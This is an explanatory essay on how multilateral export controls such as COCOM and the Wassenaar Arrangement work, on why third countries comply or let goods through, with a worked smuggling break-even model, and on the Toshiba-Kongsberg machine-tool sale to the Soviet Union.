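# Do voluntary multilateral export controls stop strategic goods passing through third countries?

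## What do multilateral export controls require, and of whom?

Export controls are laws that require a firm to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Many governments coordinate these laws so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply order from another. The controls cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, navigation equipment and fast computers. A strategic good is any item that a government controls because it adds to military or strategic capability.

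During the Cold War, 17 states, including the United States, Japan and much of Western Europe, restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It lasted from 1950 to 1994, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Its successor for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and has 42 participating states, including Russia, by its secretariat's count. Three other groups cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. More recently, groups of willing states have restricted exports to Russia, and the United States and some partners have restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

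The target is the state the controls are aimed at. A third country is any state other than the controlling exporter and the target, whether or not it has joined the controls. Re-export is the shipment of an item from the country that first imported it to another country, and it may be legal. It becomes diversion when the item goes to a user or a use that its licence or the law forbids. Replacement supply, which is not diversion, occurs when a factory outside the controls makes a comparable product and sells it to the target.

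### From the agreed list to the delivered item

Suppose a firm in Flanders, Belgium, makes an industrial laser powerful enough to be on the Wassenaar list, and a distributor in a country outside the arrangement wants to buy it.

Members negotiate the list. Government experts meet in Vienna, and the members' annual plenary adopts changes by consensus. The dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, one of them for sensors and lasers. A listed item should be a major or key element of military capability. Members are also supposed to consider whether producers outside the arrangement already sell it, and whether they can control its export in practice and describe it precisely.

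Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), members "will control" everything on the list. The secretariat calls the arrangement's decisions "politically binding", although "will control" reads like a legal duty. According to a footnote in the version as amended to 2002, France, Russia and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as a reference list to help them select goods.

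The entry does not bind the Flemish firm until the firm's own legal system adopts it. The European Union does this through *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). The European Commission amends the regulation's Annex I to match what member states have accepted in the international groups, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. Adoption can take most of a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as a source for changes made in November 2025. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency for dual-use exports, wrote the plenary decisions of December 2022 into its own list in October 2023.

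A firm needs an authorisation to export any item listed in Annex I, and each EU member state must set penalties for breaches. Flanders and Wallonia also require a licence for unlisted dual-use items when the exporter has grounds to suspect a use in weapons of mass destruction, or a military use in a country under an arms embargo (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Exporters elsewhere in the Union may face no such rule. In the United States, by contrast, BIS determines whether a sale needs a licence by combining its list of items with a chart of countries.

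The firm applies to the licensing authority at home and states who will use the laser, where and for what. The authority must weigh international commitments, sanctions, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, but the decision is national. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, a refusal by one member does not oblige any other member to refuse the same sale. For items on the more sensitive parts of the list, a member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal must notify the rest within 60 days, by which time the sale has been licensed and the goods may already have been delivered.

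EU states have tighter duties towards one another. Before deciding, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction, and consult the state that refused. It may still approve the sale if it notifies the other member states and explains why. The EU regulation gives a veto only to a state where the goods are located. If the laser is in a Dutch warehouse when the firm applies in Belgium, the Netherlands can object within ten working days, and for most destinations that objection binds Belgium. Any other member state that fears for its essential security interests can only ask for non-binding consultations.

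Individual EU licences also depend on an end-use statement, in which the customer declares what it will do with the goods, though the authority may waive the statement for some applications. The customer's promises vary. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains a non-binding model, which members revised in 2022. The 2018 version treats the end user's details and the declared use as essential, but lists a promise not to re-export and consent to on-site inspection as optional. It also counts a buyer that resells the goods on its local market as the end user. The distributor in the example could therefore complete the essential parts of the form truthfully without naming anyone who will use the laser.

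EU law is stricter on exports than on foreign goods passing through the Union. Under the regulation, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, exporters must prove to customs that they hold any necessary licence. A member state may also hold back a licensed shipment if it suspects that the licensing authority lacked relevant information or that circumstances have changed. Authorities may prohibit the transit of listed items that might serve the weapons and military uses described above, but the article on transit does not require them to.

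The exporting state has much less control over the laser once it arrives. The EU definition of an export covers goods that leave the Union's customs territory. A later sale from the distributor's warehouse falls outside it, so the exporting state must rely on conditions in the licence, on the buyer's promises or on the government of the country where the warehouse stands. The United States claims wider authority, known as extraterritorial control, and applies its rules to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. For example, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a rule on advanced computing items, generally requires a seller using either of two licence exceptions to have a written purchase order, whether it is exporting from the United States, re-exporting from a third country or transferring the item inside one. To enforce such rules, American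 officials still have to learn of the transaction and find a way to penalise the firm.

The last step is an inspection to check that the laser is at the location given in the paperwork. Wassenaar's guidance lists government inspections after delivery among its optional additional measures for members. According to the guidance, these inspections happen on a "mutually voluntary basis and cannot be enforced", and their only benefit is information for future licensing decisions. An inspector who finds the laser missing can advise against the next licence, but by then the laser has already gone.

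### What "voluntary" means

Officials and scholars often call this system voluntary, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Multilateral export controls are sometimes called voluntary because the agreement behind them is not a treaty. NTI describes Wassenaar as a voluntary association that has no treaty and therefore no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. COCOM had no treaty either. A government that ignores the control list breaks a political promise. Its partners can complain, share less information or retaliate in some other field, but the arrangement itself provides no penalties.

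Others have in mind national discretion, the freedom that members keep when they carry out what they agreed. Each member decides its own licences, and other members cannot veto them. The secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement notes that implementation varies from country to country. A state can adopt every entry on the list, require a licence for every sale, and still keep its formal commitment when it grants a licence that its neighbours would refuse. The same problem exists under binding law, since the EU regulation leaves most individual decisions to national authorities.

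Controls are also voluntary in the sense that states outside the agreement have no obligations under it. The main exception is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every member. It obliges all states to control the export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution mainly concerns terrorists and other private actors, but Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that the duty to maintain domestic controls also covers transfers to states. The resolution covers conventional weapons only if they can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and a WTO guide to export regulations notes that it does not require any particular control list.

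Some non-members have their own export control laws. Kazakhstan, which is outside Wassenaar, told the Security Council's committee on the resolution that a 2007 law governs the export, re-export and transit of dual-use and military items (United Nations, 2019). The law's existence is weak evidence of how often officials use it, or against whose trade.

Exporting firms must comply with the controls once a member state has put them into law. A company that then ships a controlled item without a licence commits an offence.

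### Four kinds of third country

A transit hub is a country whose ports, free zones and trading houses handle goods on their way elsewhere. Its government may have no objection to the controls but lack the legal power to open a container, or officers who would recognise a controlled laser inside one. More capacity may well help such a government, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's guidelines on transit recommend powers to stop, inspect and seize shipments, including in free-trade zones, as well as training for customs staff.

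The lax ally has joined the controls but applies them loosely. It approves sales that its partners refuse, or seldom prosecutes firms that ship without a licence. If the problem is easy licensing, customs officers find nothing wrong because the exporter has a valid licence. Notices of refusal and consultations between governments are meant to address this, but they work only to the extent that the ally cares what its partners think.

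Some states help the target. Their governments know where the goods are going and permit or organise the trade, so better customs training would achieve little. The Wassenaar model's optional safeguards include having the buyer's own government certify the buyer's details. In these states that safeguard is worthless or worse, because false documents then carry an official stamp. Such a state is hard to distinguish from a transit hub by trade figures alone, because the same goods move along the same route. The two differ in what the government knows and what it would do if asked to act.

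A rival producer makes comparable goods itself. End-user statements and inspections don't apply to its sales, because it isn't selling the coalition's products. This is why foreign availability is one of the criteria for listing an item. Extraterritorial rules may still apply to the producer if it depends on the coalition's technology. Otherwise the coalition must persuade it to restrict its own sales.

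One country can play several of these parts at once. Its traders may re-export coalition machines while its factories learn to copy them.

### Three yardsticks of effectiveness

People who disagree about whether export controls work are often measuring different things.

The quantity arriving is the number of units that reach the target in a given period. Anyone who uses this measure has to specify whether it counts only goods made in the coalition or all comparable goods. The cost and delay to the buyer include higher prices, payments to intermediaries, waiting time and shipments lost on the way. The effect on the buyer's capability is the difference between what the target can build or do under the controls and what it could have built or done without them. Governments usually care most about capability, but it is the hardest to establish because nobody observes what would have happened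 without the controls.

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A target used to buy 100 units of a component each month, all from coalition members. Under the controls, it gets 2 units a month directly from members, 18 by re-export and 30 from producers outside the coalition, and pays 1.6 times the old price per unit.

| Per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the coalition | 100 | 2 | −98% |
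| Coalition goods by re-export | 0 | 18 | |
| All coalition goods | 100 | 20 | −80% |
| From outside producers | 0 | 30 | |
| Total units | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Price per unit (old price = 1) | 1 | 1.6 | +60% |
| Total spending | 100 | 80 | −20% |

A minister can truthfully say that the target now gets 80% fewer coalition goods, but the fall across all comparable goods is 50%. The target's spending falls by only 20%, yet the burden is heavy because it now pays 80 for a quantity that used to cost 50. An analyst who has only the value of the trade, with no information on prices, will miss this and may conclude that the controls have failed.

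These figures don't show what has happened to capability. Suppose that each missile needs one unit. If the target was building 40 missiles a month and putting the other 60 units into civilian products, it can divert units from civilian use and keep building 40. If it was building 80, output must fall to 50 or lower once stocks run out. A large stock can delay this, since 600 units would cover the monthly shortfall of 50 for a year. If the outside producers' units are also worse, so that two do the work of one coalition unit, the 50 units are worth only 35 of the old kind, which is fewer than even the programme of 40 missiles needs.

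The example also shows that re-exports and outside supply are separate problems. Of the 20 coalition units that still arrive, 18 (90%) pass through third countries. If enforcement stopped all 18, the target would get 32 units a month, provided that outside producers sold no more than before. If outside producers made up the missing 18, the target would still get 50.

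## Why would anyone outside the agreement comply?

Coalition goods reach a target through a third country when a trader there expects to profit from the sale and the local government doesn't stop it. If the country is outside the agreement, neither the trader nor the government has promised the coalition anything, so whether they comply will depend mostly on what they would lose by complying.

### The trader's calculation

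Suppose that a trading company in a transit hub buys a server for $300,000. A buyer in the target country will pay $450,000 for it, and moving it there costs $30,000 in freight, false paperwork and payments to intermediaries. If the server arrives, the trader gains $120,000. If customs officers seize it on the way, the trader loses the server and the moving costs, $330,000 in all. With p as the chance of seizure, smuggling pays on average when

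(1 − p) × 120,000 > p × 330,000

Suppose a trader makes $120,000 on each shipment of smuggled chips that gets through and loses $330,000 on each one that is seized. The trade is profitable while officers catch fewer than about 27% of shipments (120/450). A fine of $600,000 on top of the seizure raises the loss to $930,000 and lowers the break-even rate to about 11% (120/1,050). These figures are invented, and actual margins may be quite different.

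More generally, if R is the resale price, C the purchase price, M the cost of moving the item and F the fine, the break-even chance of seizure is (R − C − M) / (R + F). A government can therefore make up for rare inspections with heavy fines, but the fines soon become unrealistic. If officers seize one shipment in 20, the fine has to reach $1.95 million to make smuggling unprofitable. At one in 50, it has to reach $5.55 million, which a small trading company probably can't pay. A company with no assets that closes the day after the seizure pays no fine, so its break-even chance is back at 27%.

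Controls also make the server scarce, which raises the resale price, so enforcement that stops most traders increases the profit for those who continue. At $600,000, the trader would gain $270,000 on each delivery. Smuggling would then be profitable on average if the chance of seizure were below 45% without the fine, or below 22.5% with it.

The calculation covers a single shipment, but many smugglers trade repeatedly. A trader who sends ten servers, each with a 10% risk of seizure and no fine, has a 65% chance of losing at least one but still makes $750,000 on average. Someone who can start again under a new company name may treat seizures as a running cost. An authorised distributor has more to lose. If one seizure would end a legitimate business worth $2 million to its owner, the break-even risk of seizure drops to about 5%, even without a fine. Controls are therefore likely to drive out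 established firms first and leave the trade to firms with little to lose.

The calculation also leaves out prison. The threat of prison can deter an owner who is willing to let a shell company go bankrupt, but only if the owner lives or travels where a court can reach them.

The timing of discovery also matters. Suppose investigators discover the sale two years after delivery. The target keeps the server and the trader keeps the $450,000, so the trader can lose only the fine. If the fine is $600,000, the trader breaks even at a 20% chance of having to pay it. If there is no fine, the trader loses nothing. The case may still discourage the next sale.

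### The transit government's choice

The government of the transit hub faces a similar calculation with much less reliable numbers. It earns taxes and port fees from the trade and would have to pay officers to police it. If it doesn't police the trade, it risks losing access to the coalition's technology and faces the threat of penalties, including secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned target.

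Suppose the trade is worth $40 million a year to the country and policing it would cost $10 million, so compliance costs $50 million a year. If the controlling states could withhold technology and investment worth $200 million a year, complying is worthwhile only if the government believes there is more than a 25% chance that they would do so. A modest threat that the government believes may therefore achieve more than a large one that looks like a bluff.

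The transit state bears the cost of enforcement, while most of the security benefit goes to the coalition. Even a sympathetic government will therefore tend to employ fewer inspectors than the coalition would like, unless the coalition pays for them. The coalition can't easily work out how much to pay, either. In *On Compliance*, a study of treaties, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) describe the economists' rule of adding enforcement until the last unit costs as much as the extra compliance is worth. They object that nobody can quantify these costs and benefits, so governments settle the level of enforcement politically.

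Domestic politics can discourage compliance even when security interests favor it. According to ACSS (2018), a professional association of sanctions specialists, third-country governments weigh their foreign policy against the commercial interests of their constituents. Much of the resulting trade is open and legal because those governments have refused to join the sanctions. Threats can also provoke resistance. When the United States threatened secondary sanctions against European firms that traded with Iran, the European Union turned to legislation that would bar its firms from complying.

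A government can also comply partially by passing an export control law and seizing an occasional shipment, while leaving most containers uninspected. This may satisfy foreign diplomats for some time. Chayes and Chayes allow that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps, although building an effective regulator also requires money and technical judgement.

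### What the last holdout gains

Each government's choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose five hubs each handle 20 servers a month at a margin of $50,000 a server, so traders in each hub make $1 million a month. If four hubs then close the route and the target will still buy 60 servers a month at a margin of $120,000 each, traders in the fifth hub make $7.2 million a month. Its government would give up far more by closing the route than any of the other four did.

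In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) argues that as more states join a coalition imposing economic sanctions, the profit from defecting rises and each member becomes harder to monitor. One of his examples is the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union after its invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other main exporters pledged to limit their sales. The Soviet Union soon offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina left the coalition. Australia and then Canada increased their sales. Soviet grain imports reached a record 31 million tonnes in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

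Grain is unusually hard to control because many countries grow it. According to trade theory that Drezner cites, a sanctioning state needs more than half of the productive capacity to affect the target's terms of trade when buyers can easily substitute the good. A coalition has a much better chance of controlling a specialised machine with only two or three makers. But a transit hub can still undermine the controls if it can buy the machine, even if it can't make one.

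A lone holdout also attracts more pressure. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned the commercial ivory trade, and Japan could legally have exempted itself. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan's offer to host the next conference was in doubt. Japan accepted the ban, its environment chief said, "to avoid isolation in the international community". Chayes and Chayes cite the case in arguing that scholars have overestimated the free-rider problem, in which each state leaves the effort to others. They argue that states that gain enough from an agreement will keep to it despite some defections, although it may collapse once defections pass a critical level. The last hub is more likely to hold out if its profit grows faster than the pressure on it.

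### Inability or self-interest?

Chayes and Chayes believe that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. States spend years negotiating commitments that suit them, and officials then follow the rules routinely because reconsidering every decision would take too many resources. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, weak administration and the time it takes to change an economy. Their example from export controls is Iraq, which found suppliers for its nuclear weapons programme in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect governments to be most willing and able to stop such sales. They mainly recommend technical help, openness and persuasion, and would reserve coercion for egregious cases. They don't expect perfect compliance, and point out that American police tolerate average speeds about ten miles an hour above the limit on interstate highways.

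This account only partly fits export controls. It concerns treaties, which the parties have accepted as law, so duty is a weaker reason to comply for Wassenaar's members and weaker still for a hub outside the arrangement. However, a shortage of trained officials is at least as likely outside an agreement as inside it. Chayes and Chayes admit that no one can statistically verify their assumption that states generally tend to comply. They also distinguish compliance from effectiveness. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

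Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that a good compliance record may reflect easy promises. They compare states to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals but still make few mistakes because they switch to simpler pieces. They focus on an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat and need stronger punishment. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

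The argument made by Downs and colleagues applies directly to control lists. If members list only goods they would have refused to sell anyway, compliance will be nearly perfect but the list will have changed nothing. To estimate depth, they use the situation at the time of signing, or the trend before it, as a rough substitute for what would have happened without the agreement. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

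Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 international rules limited the oil that ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a standard that shipping authorities could easily monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The case can't settle the dispute, because easy monitoring also made the penalty practical. It does suggest that inspections achieve more when ships that fail them are penalized.

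### Institutions and unreliable allies

Research on economic sanctions comes closer to the problem of outsiders, because the state that wants sanctions must first persuade others to join. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that potential partners hold back if they expect the leading state to change its mind. The leader can make its commitment credible by accepting visible costs and by working through an international institution, where going back on its word would damage more than one policy. She also found that each state that joins makes joining more attractive to the next, while each defection makes it less attractive. Drezner adopts this contagion effect.

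Drezner tried to explain why at least four earlier studies had concluded that successful sanctions involved the least cooperation among the states imposing them. In his analysis of 110 episodes between 1914 and 1990, more cooperation went with larger concessions from the target when an international organisation backed the sanctions, but with smaller concessions when none did. Without that backing, unilateral sanctions therefore did better than those imposed by a loose coalition.

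His explanation is that the target of a loose coalition waits for it to fall apart. An international organisation can reassure members that the others are holding firm, pay those that are wavering and help leaders resist pressure from exporters at home. Smuggling by private firms explains less of the pattern. The target's costs rose with cooperation even when no organisation was involved, which would not have happened if smuggling had cancelled out the effect of additional partners.

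The finding is less discouraging for export controls than it first appears, because Drezner measures success by what the target concedes. Controls on strategic goods may succeed by making a weapon slower or more expensive to build, even if the target concedes nothing. If success is measured by cost to the target, his evidence favours broad coalitions, including informal ones. His comparison of sanctions with and without institutional backing also includes only 24 episodes that had it, and organisations may have chosen to support sanctions that were more likely to succeed anyway.

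Bryan Early, another political scientist, studied the third states themselves. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, he examined 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies of the sanctioning state were more likely than other states to undercut it through trade. His 2015 book, *Busted Sanctions*, covers their motives. According to the chapter abstracts in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Busted Sanctions*, governments that help a target through trade mostly want profit, while those that send aid want the sanctions to fail. Governments with this second motive still prefer trade where it is feasible, because it earns them money, whereas they have to pay for aid.

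Stanford University Press' *Introduction for Busted Sanctions* describes how the United Arab Emirates, a close military ally of the United States since 1994, and Turkey, a NATO member, both undercut American and European financial sanctions on Iran. The nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan also used Dubai as a hub for supplying Iran.

Early thinks that an alliance with the United States protects a government that trades with a sanctioned state. In a passage reprinted in the course text *Sanctions Enforcement*, he argues that allies cooperate when they lose little by it and trade with the sanctioned state when the profits are high. The United States therefore finds it easiest to win over the allies whose help matters least. This may apply less to strategic goods than to ordinary trade, because an ally has its own reasons not to arm a state that might attack it. Some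 of what a third state sells to the sanctioned state may also be its own goods, replacing those the sanctioned state can no longer buy elsewhere, rather than re-exports.

### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree about who will let goods through and what would stop them, which makes it possible to compare them with actual cases.

| Theory | Where leaks should be worst | What should reduce them | Evidence against it |
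|---|---|---|---|
| Chayes and Chayes | States with unclear rules or few trained officials | Clearer lists, training and time | Capable states that ignore leaks after others report them |
| Downs and colleagues | States that lose most by complying | Penalties larger than the gain from cheating | Costly controls that last for years without penalties |
| Martin | Partners that doubt the leader's resolve | A leader that bears visible costs and works through an institution | Partners that stay out despite both |
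| Drezner | Ad hoc coalitions, increasingly over time | An organisation that reassures and pays members | An ad hoc coalition that holds despite tempting offers |
| Early | Commercial states, allies included | Lower profits from the trade | Allies that give up lucrative sales while others take them |

These explanations are often hard to separate in practice. American officials may offer a transit state customs training and threaten its banks in the same month, and a fall in re-exports afterwards could be due to either. The customs service's existing strengths can help distinguish the explanations. If its officers regularly find hidden drugs or untaxed cigarettes but never a controlled chip, they may lack the training to recognise one, and a few weeks of instruction should help. If seizures stay at zero after the training, self-interest is the more likely explanation.

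## Did COCOM's members keep rules that bound no one in law?

Western governments set up COCOM in 1949, and from January 1950 their delegates met in Paris to agree on which goods to withhold from communist states. Although they had signed no treaty, most members followed the agreed lists when selling directly to the Soviet bloc. They took less care over sales to Western buyers who might pass the goods on. Companies in two member states, Japan and Norway, committed the most notorious breach of the 1980s.

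### One objection was enough

By the end, COCOM's members were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses (Grimmett, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, 2006). Each government then wrote some version of the lists into its own law and enforced it with its own officials.

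A West German firm that wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet hospital, for example, applied to its own government. The government could decide alone on the less sensitive goods, which made up about half of the industrial list. For the rest, a government that supported the sale had to ask COCOM for an exception and describe the computer, the hospital and the intended use. The other members had 18 days to answer, with two more weeks if they hadn't reached a decision. They could ask for conditions, such as a less powerful model. If any member objected, the request failed. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, members can still make a sale that another member has refused.

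Luxembourg formally had the same veto as the United States, but Grimmett writes that the United States was the member most likely to use it.

The veto applied only to sales that a government chose to submit. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes the case of the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker that applied in 1976 to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry, then relented because France was already supplying comparable machines. COCOM rejected the request on the grounds that France had never admitted to supplying them, and Cyril Bath lost the order. France had in fact exported its presses to the Soviet Union without asking COCOM.

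Members also needed unanimity to take an item off the lists. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), a report by a panel of the American National Academies, criticised this rule because one objection could force the other governments to keep a control they no longer believed in. They might then accept it in name but enforce it laxly. Officials in Europe and Asia told the panel that the list was far too long to police.

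The exceptions procedure also made members suspicious of one another. The United States submitted most of the requests, at first for exports to the Soviet Union and later for exports to China. Foreigners often concluded that American firms were trying to get into the market first, while Americans thought the number of requests proved that they obeyed rules others ignored. The panel, itself American, looked for evidence that the United States had used exceptions for commercial advantage and found none. Smaller governments had few technical experts and asked their own industries to assess foreign requests, so exporters feared that competitors were learning their plans.

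### Why governments went along

COCOM itself could hardly have forced anyone to comply. It had no power to penalise a member, a permanent staff of about a dozen, and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. In Drezner's theory, an international organisation holds a coalition together partly by paying members that waver, which COCOM couldn't have afforded to do.

The United States could put pressure on other members to keep the rules. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that allowed strategic exports to the embargoed states, when much of Western Europe was still recovering from the war. Later the leverage came from technology. Foreign firms needed American approval to re-export certain American products, and sometimes to export their own products containing enough controlled American parts. No other member had such a rule, and the main allies refused to help enforce it.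 The National Academies panel doubted that it achieved much, because officials in Washington were unlikely to deter dubious sales from a distance if the host government did not, and because the allies made equally advanced goods of their own.

Persuasion had more success in the 1980s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, members agreed to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions to the general embargo. In 1981 President Reagan persuaded allied leaders to call COCOM's first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. Over the next few years members added robotics, chip-making equipment and more machine tools to the list, and ended a ten-year argument about computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. They did this during a recession and a bitter quarrel over American attempts to block a Siberian gas pipeline. The panel attributed their agreement to the fact that no ally seriously disputed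 the basic premise that leading Western technology in Soviet hands was a military threat. In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of COCOM, Mastanduno also describes this as effective cooperation, and makes American leadership the theme of his chapter on 1981 to 1989.

Members also had fairly little trade to lose by complying. Trade with the East made up 2% to 6% of the larger West European countries' total trade, by figures that Wrubel cites, and less than 2% of American exports. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* likewise attributes part of the controls' effectiveness to the small volume of trade between the blocs. If members gave up little by complying, the agreement was less demanding than its long lists suggest. The fact that COCOM lasted for more than four decades without penalising a member is then weaker evidence against the argument by Downs and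 colleagues that demanding agreements need strong punishment.

### Uneven zeal

Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, notes that American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did. In the late 1980s the American control list had 214 categories, 124 of which matched COCOM's. Richard Perle, who had run export control policy at the Pentagon and wanted COCOM strengthened, counted 488 officials in the American export licensing office and six in Norway's.

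When it was unclear whether the list covered a product, American companies tended to refuse the order or apply for a licence, while foreign companies were more likely to ship. Governments could be lax too. Japan's trade ministry let a shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union a $48.6 million floating dock, the largest in the country, although Japan's Defence Agency had warned of its military uses. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions until 1987 because it feared that pressure would break up the committee.

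Members differed most over exports to other Western countries, from which a buyer could re-export the goods to the East. Few members investigated customers before granting a licence or checked on the goods afterwards, and few kept a formal list of banned buyers. The National Academies panel called surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system. Neutral states such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were well-known routes for such re-exports.

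On balance, the panel judged COCOM "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" and far more reliable than it had been a few years earlier. This conclusion suited the panel, which wanted Washington to lift its controls on trade among allies. Lifting them would be safe only if the allies could be trusted to control exports to countries outside the group. But the panel also published a good deal of evidence against its conclusion.

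### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, for machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Wrubel traces the order to John Walker, an American naval spy from whom Moscow learned that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

Wako Koeki turned to Toshiba Machine, a company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. A computer controlled nine axes of movement at once, so the machine could cut complicated curved blades. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers and software. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest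 trading houses, handled the export. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it had used its normal broker to avoid arousing suspicion.

COCOM's rules prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, as King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that it was shipping a different model, with only two axes, to a civilian power plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for simpler machines. Both companies obtained licences, but the machines went to a shipyard. Nobody at the Japanese ministry noticed that the goods did not match the licence, and the Japanese press later alleged that ministry staff had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get round the rules. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to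 install the equipment. In 1983 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four more propeller machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million, and passed them off as drilling machines.

Earlier smugglers had usually sent their goods through third countries. In this case the sellers did not try to hide the destination and lied only about what they were selling and what it was for. Better policing of transit ports would therefore not have stopped them, but an inspector in Japan might have, by comparing the crate's contents with the licence.

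Japanese and Pentagon officials gave conflicting accounts of how the breach was discovered. Japanese officials said that the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and wrote to COCOM in December 1985 when nobody did. Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. In one version, the first clue was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Both accounts may be partly true, but if the Japanese account is right, the authorities learned of the breach only because a blackmail attempt failed. The public learned of it in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

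The governments then moved quickly. According to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), Japanese police raided 14 of Toshiba Machine's offices and staff homes on 30 April and later arrested two senior officials. Japan banned the company from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, banned C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months, and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the chairman and the chief executive of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, although the parent's own investigation concluded that it had known nothing. In September Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five.

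Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary responsible for the sale and charged its sales manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. It charged none of the seven other people under investigation. The two-year time limit for prosecuting export offences expired on 4 June, the day after the investigators finished. The government proposed extending the limit to ten years.

The United States found it harder to punish the companies, because the machines contained no American goods or technology and so American export law didn't apply. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate rejected a permanent ban on the two companies' products by 78 votes to 19, but approved one lasting two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that sanctions would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate. IBM, General Electric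 and other large companies lobbied against the ban, and Apple pointed out that Toshiba was the only supplier of one of its printers. The administration also declined to renew an export licence held by a Toshiba subsidiary and began to examine the two firms' defence contracts more closely. Under the 1988 trade act, companies convicted of selling COCOM-controlled goods without a licence would lose access to the American market for two to five years.

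These penalties were large compared with the sale. King's College London reports an estimate that the one-year Japanese ban alone cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million. The two orders together brought in $28.1 million, so even if all of it had been profit, the company would have lost money on average if the chance of such a ban was above 28%. Its managers presumably thought the risk was much lower, and the company was not punished until several years later, when the Soviet Union already had the machines.

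### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American officials and politicians had no doubt that the new propellers made Soviet submarines harder to detect. One Pentagon official said that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but now only from 10. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991), whose panel had access to secret intelligence, states as fact, without giving the evidence, that the propellers made Soviet submarines and surface ships substantially harder to detect.

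There are two reasons for caution. King's College London found claims of damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to estimate it. American officials also changed their minds about which machines had made the submarine propellers. They first thought it was the nine-axis machines, and later the five-axis ones.

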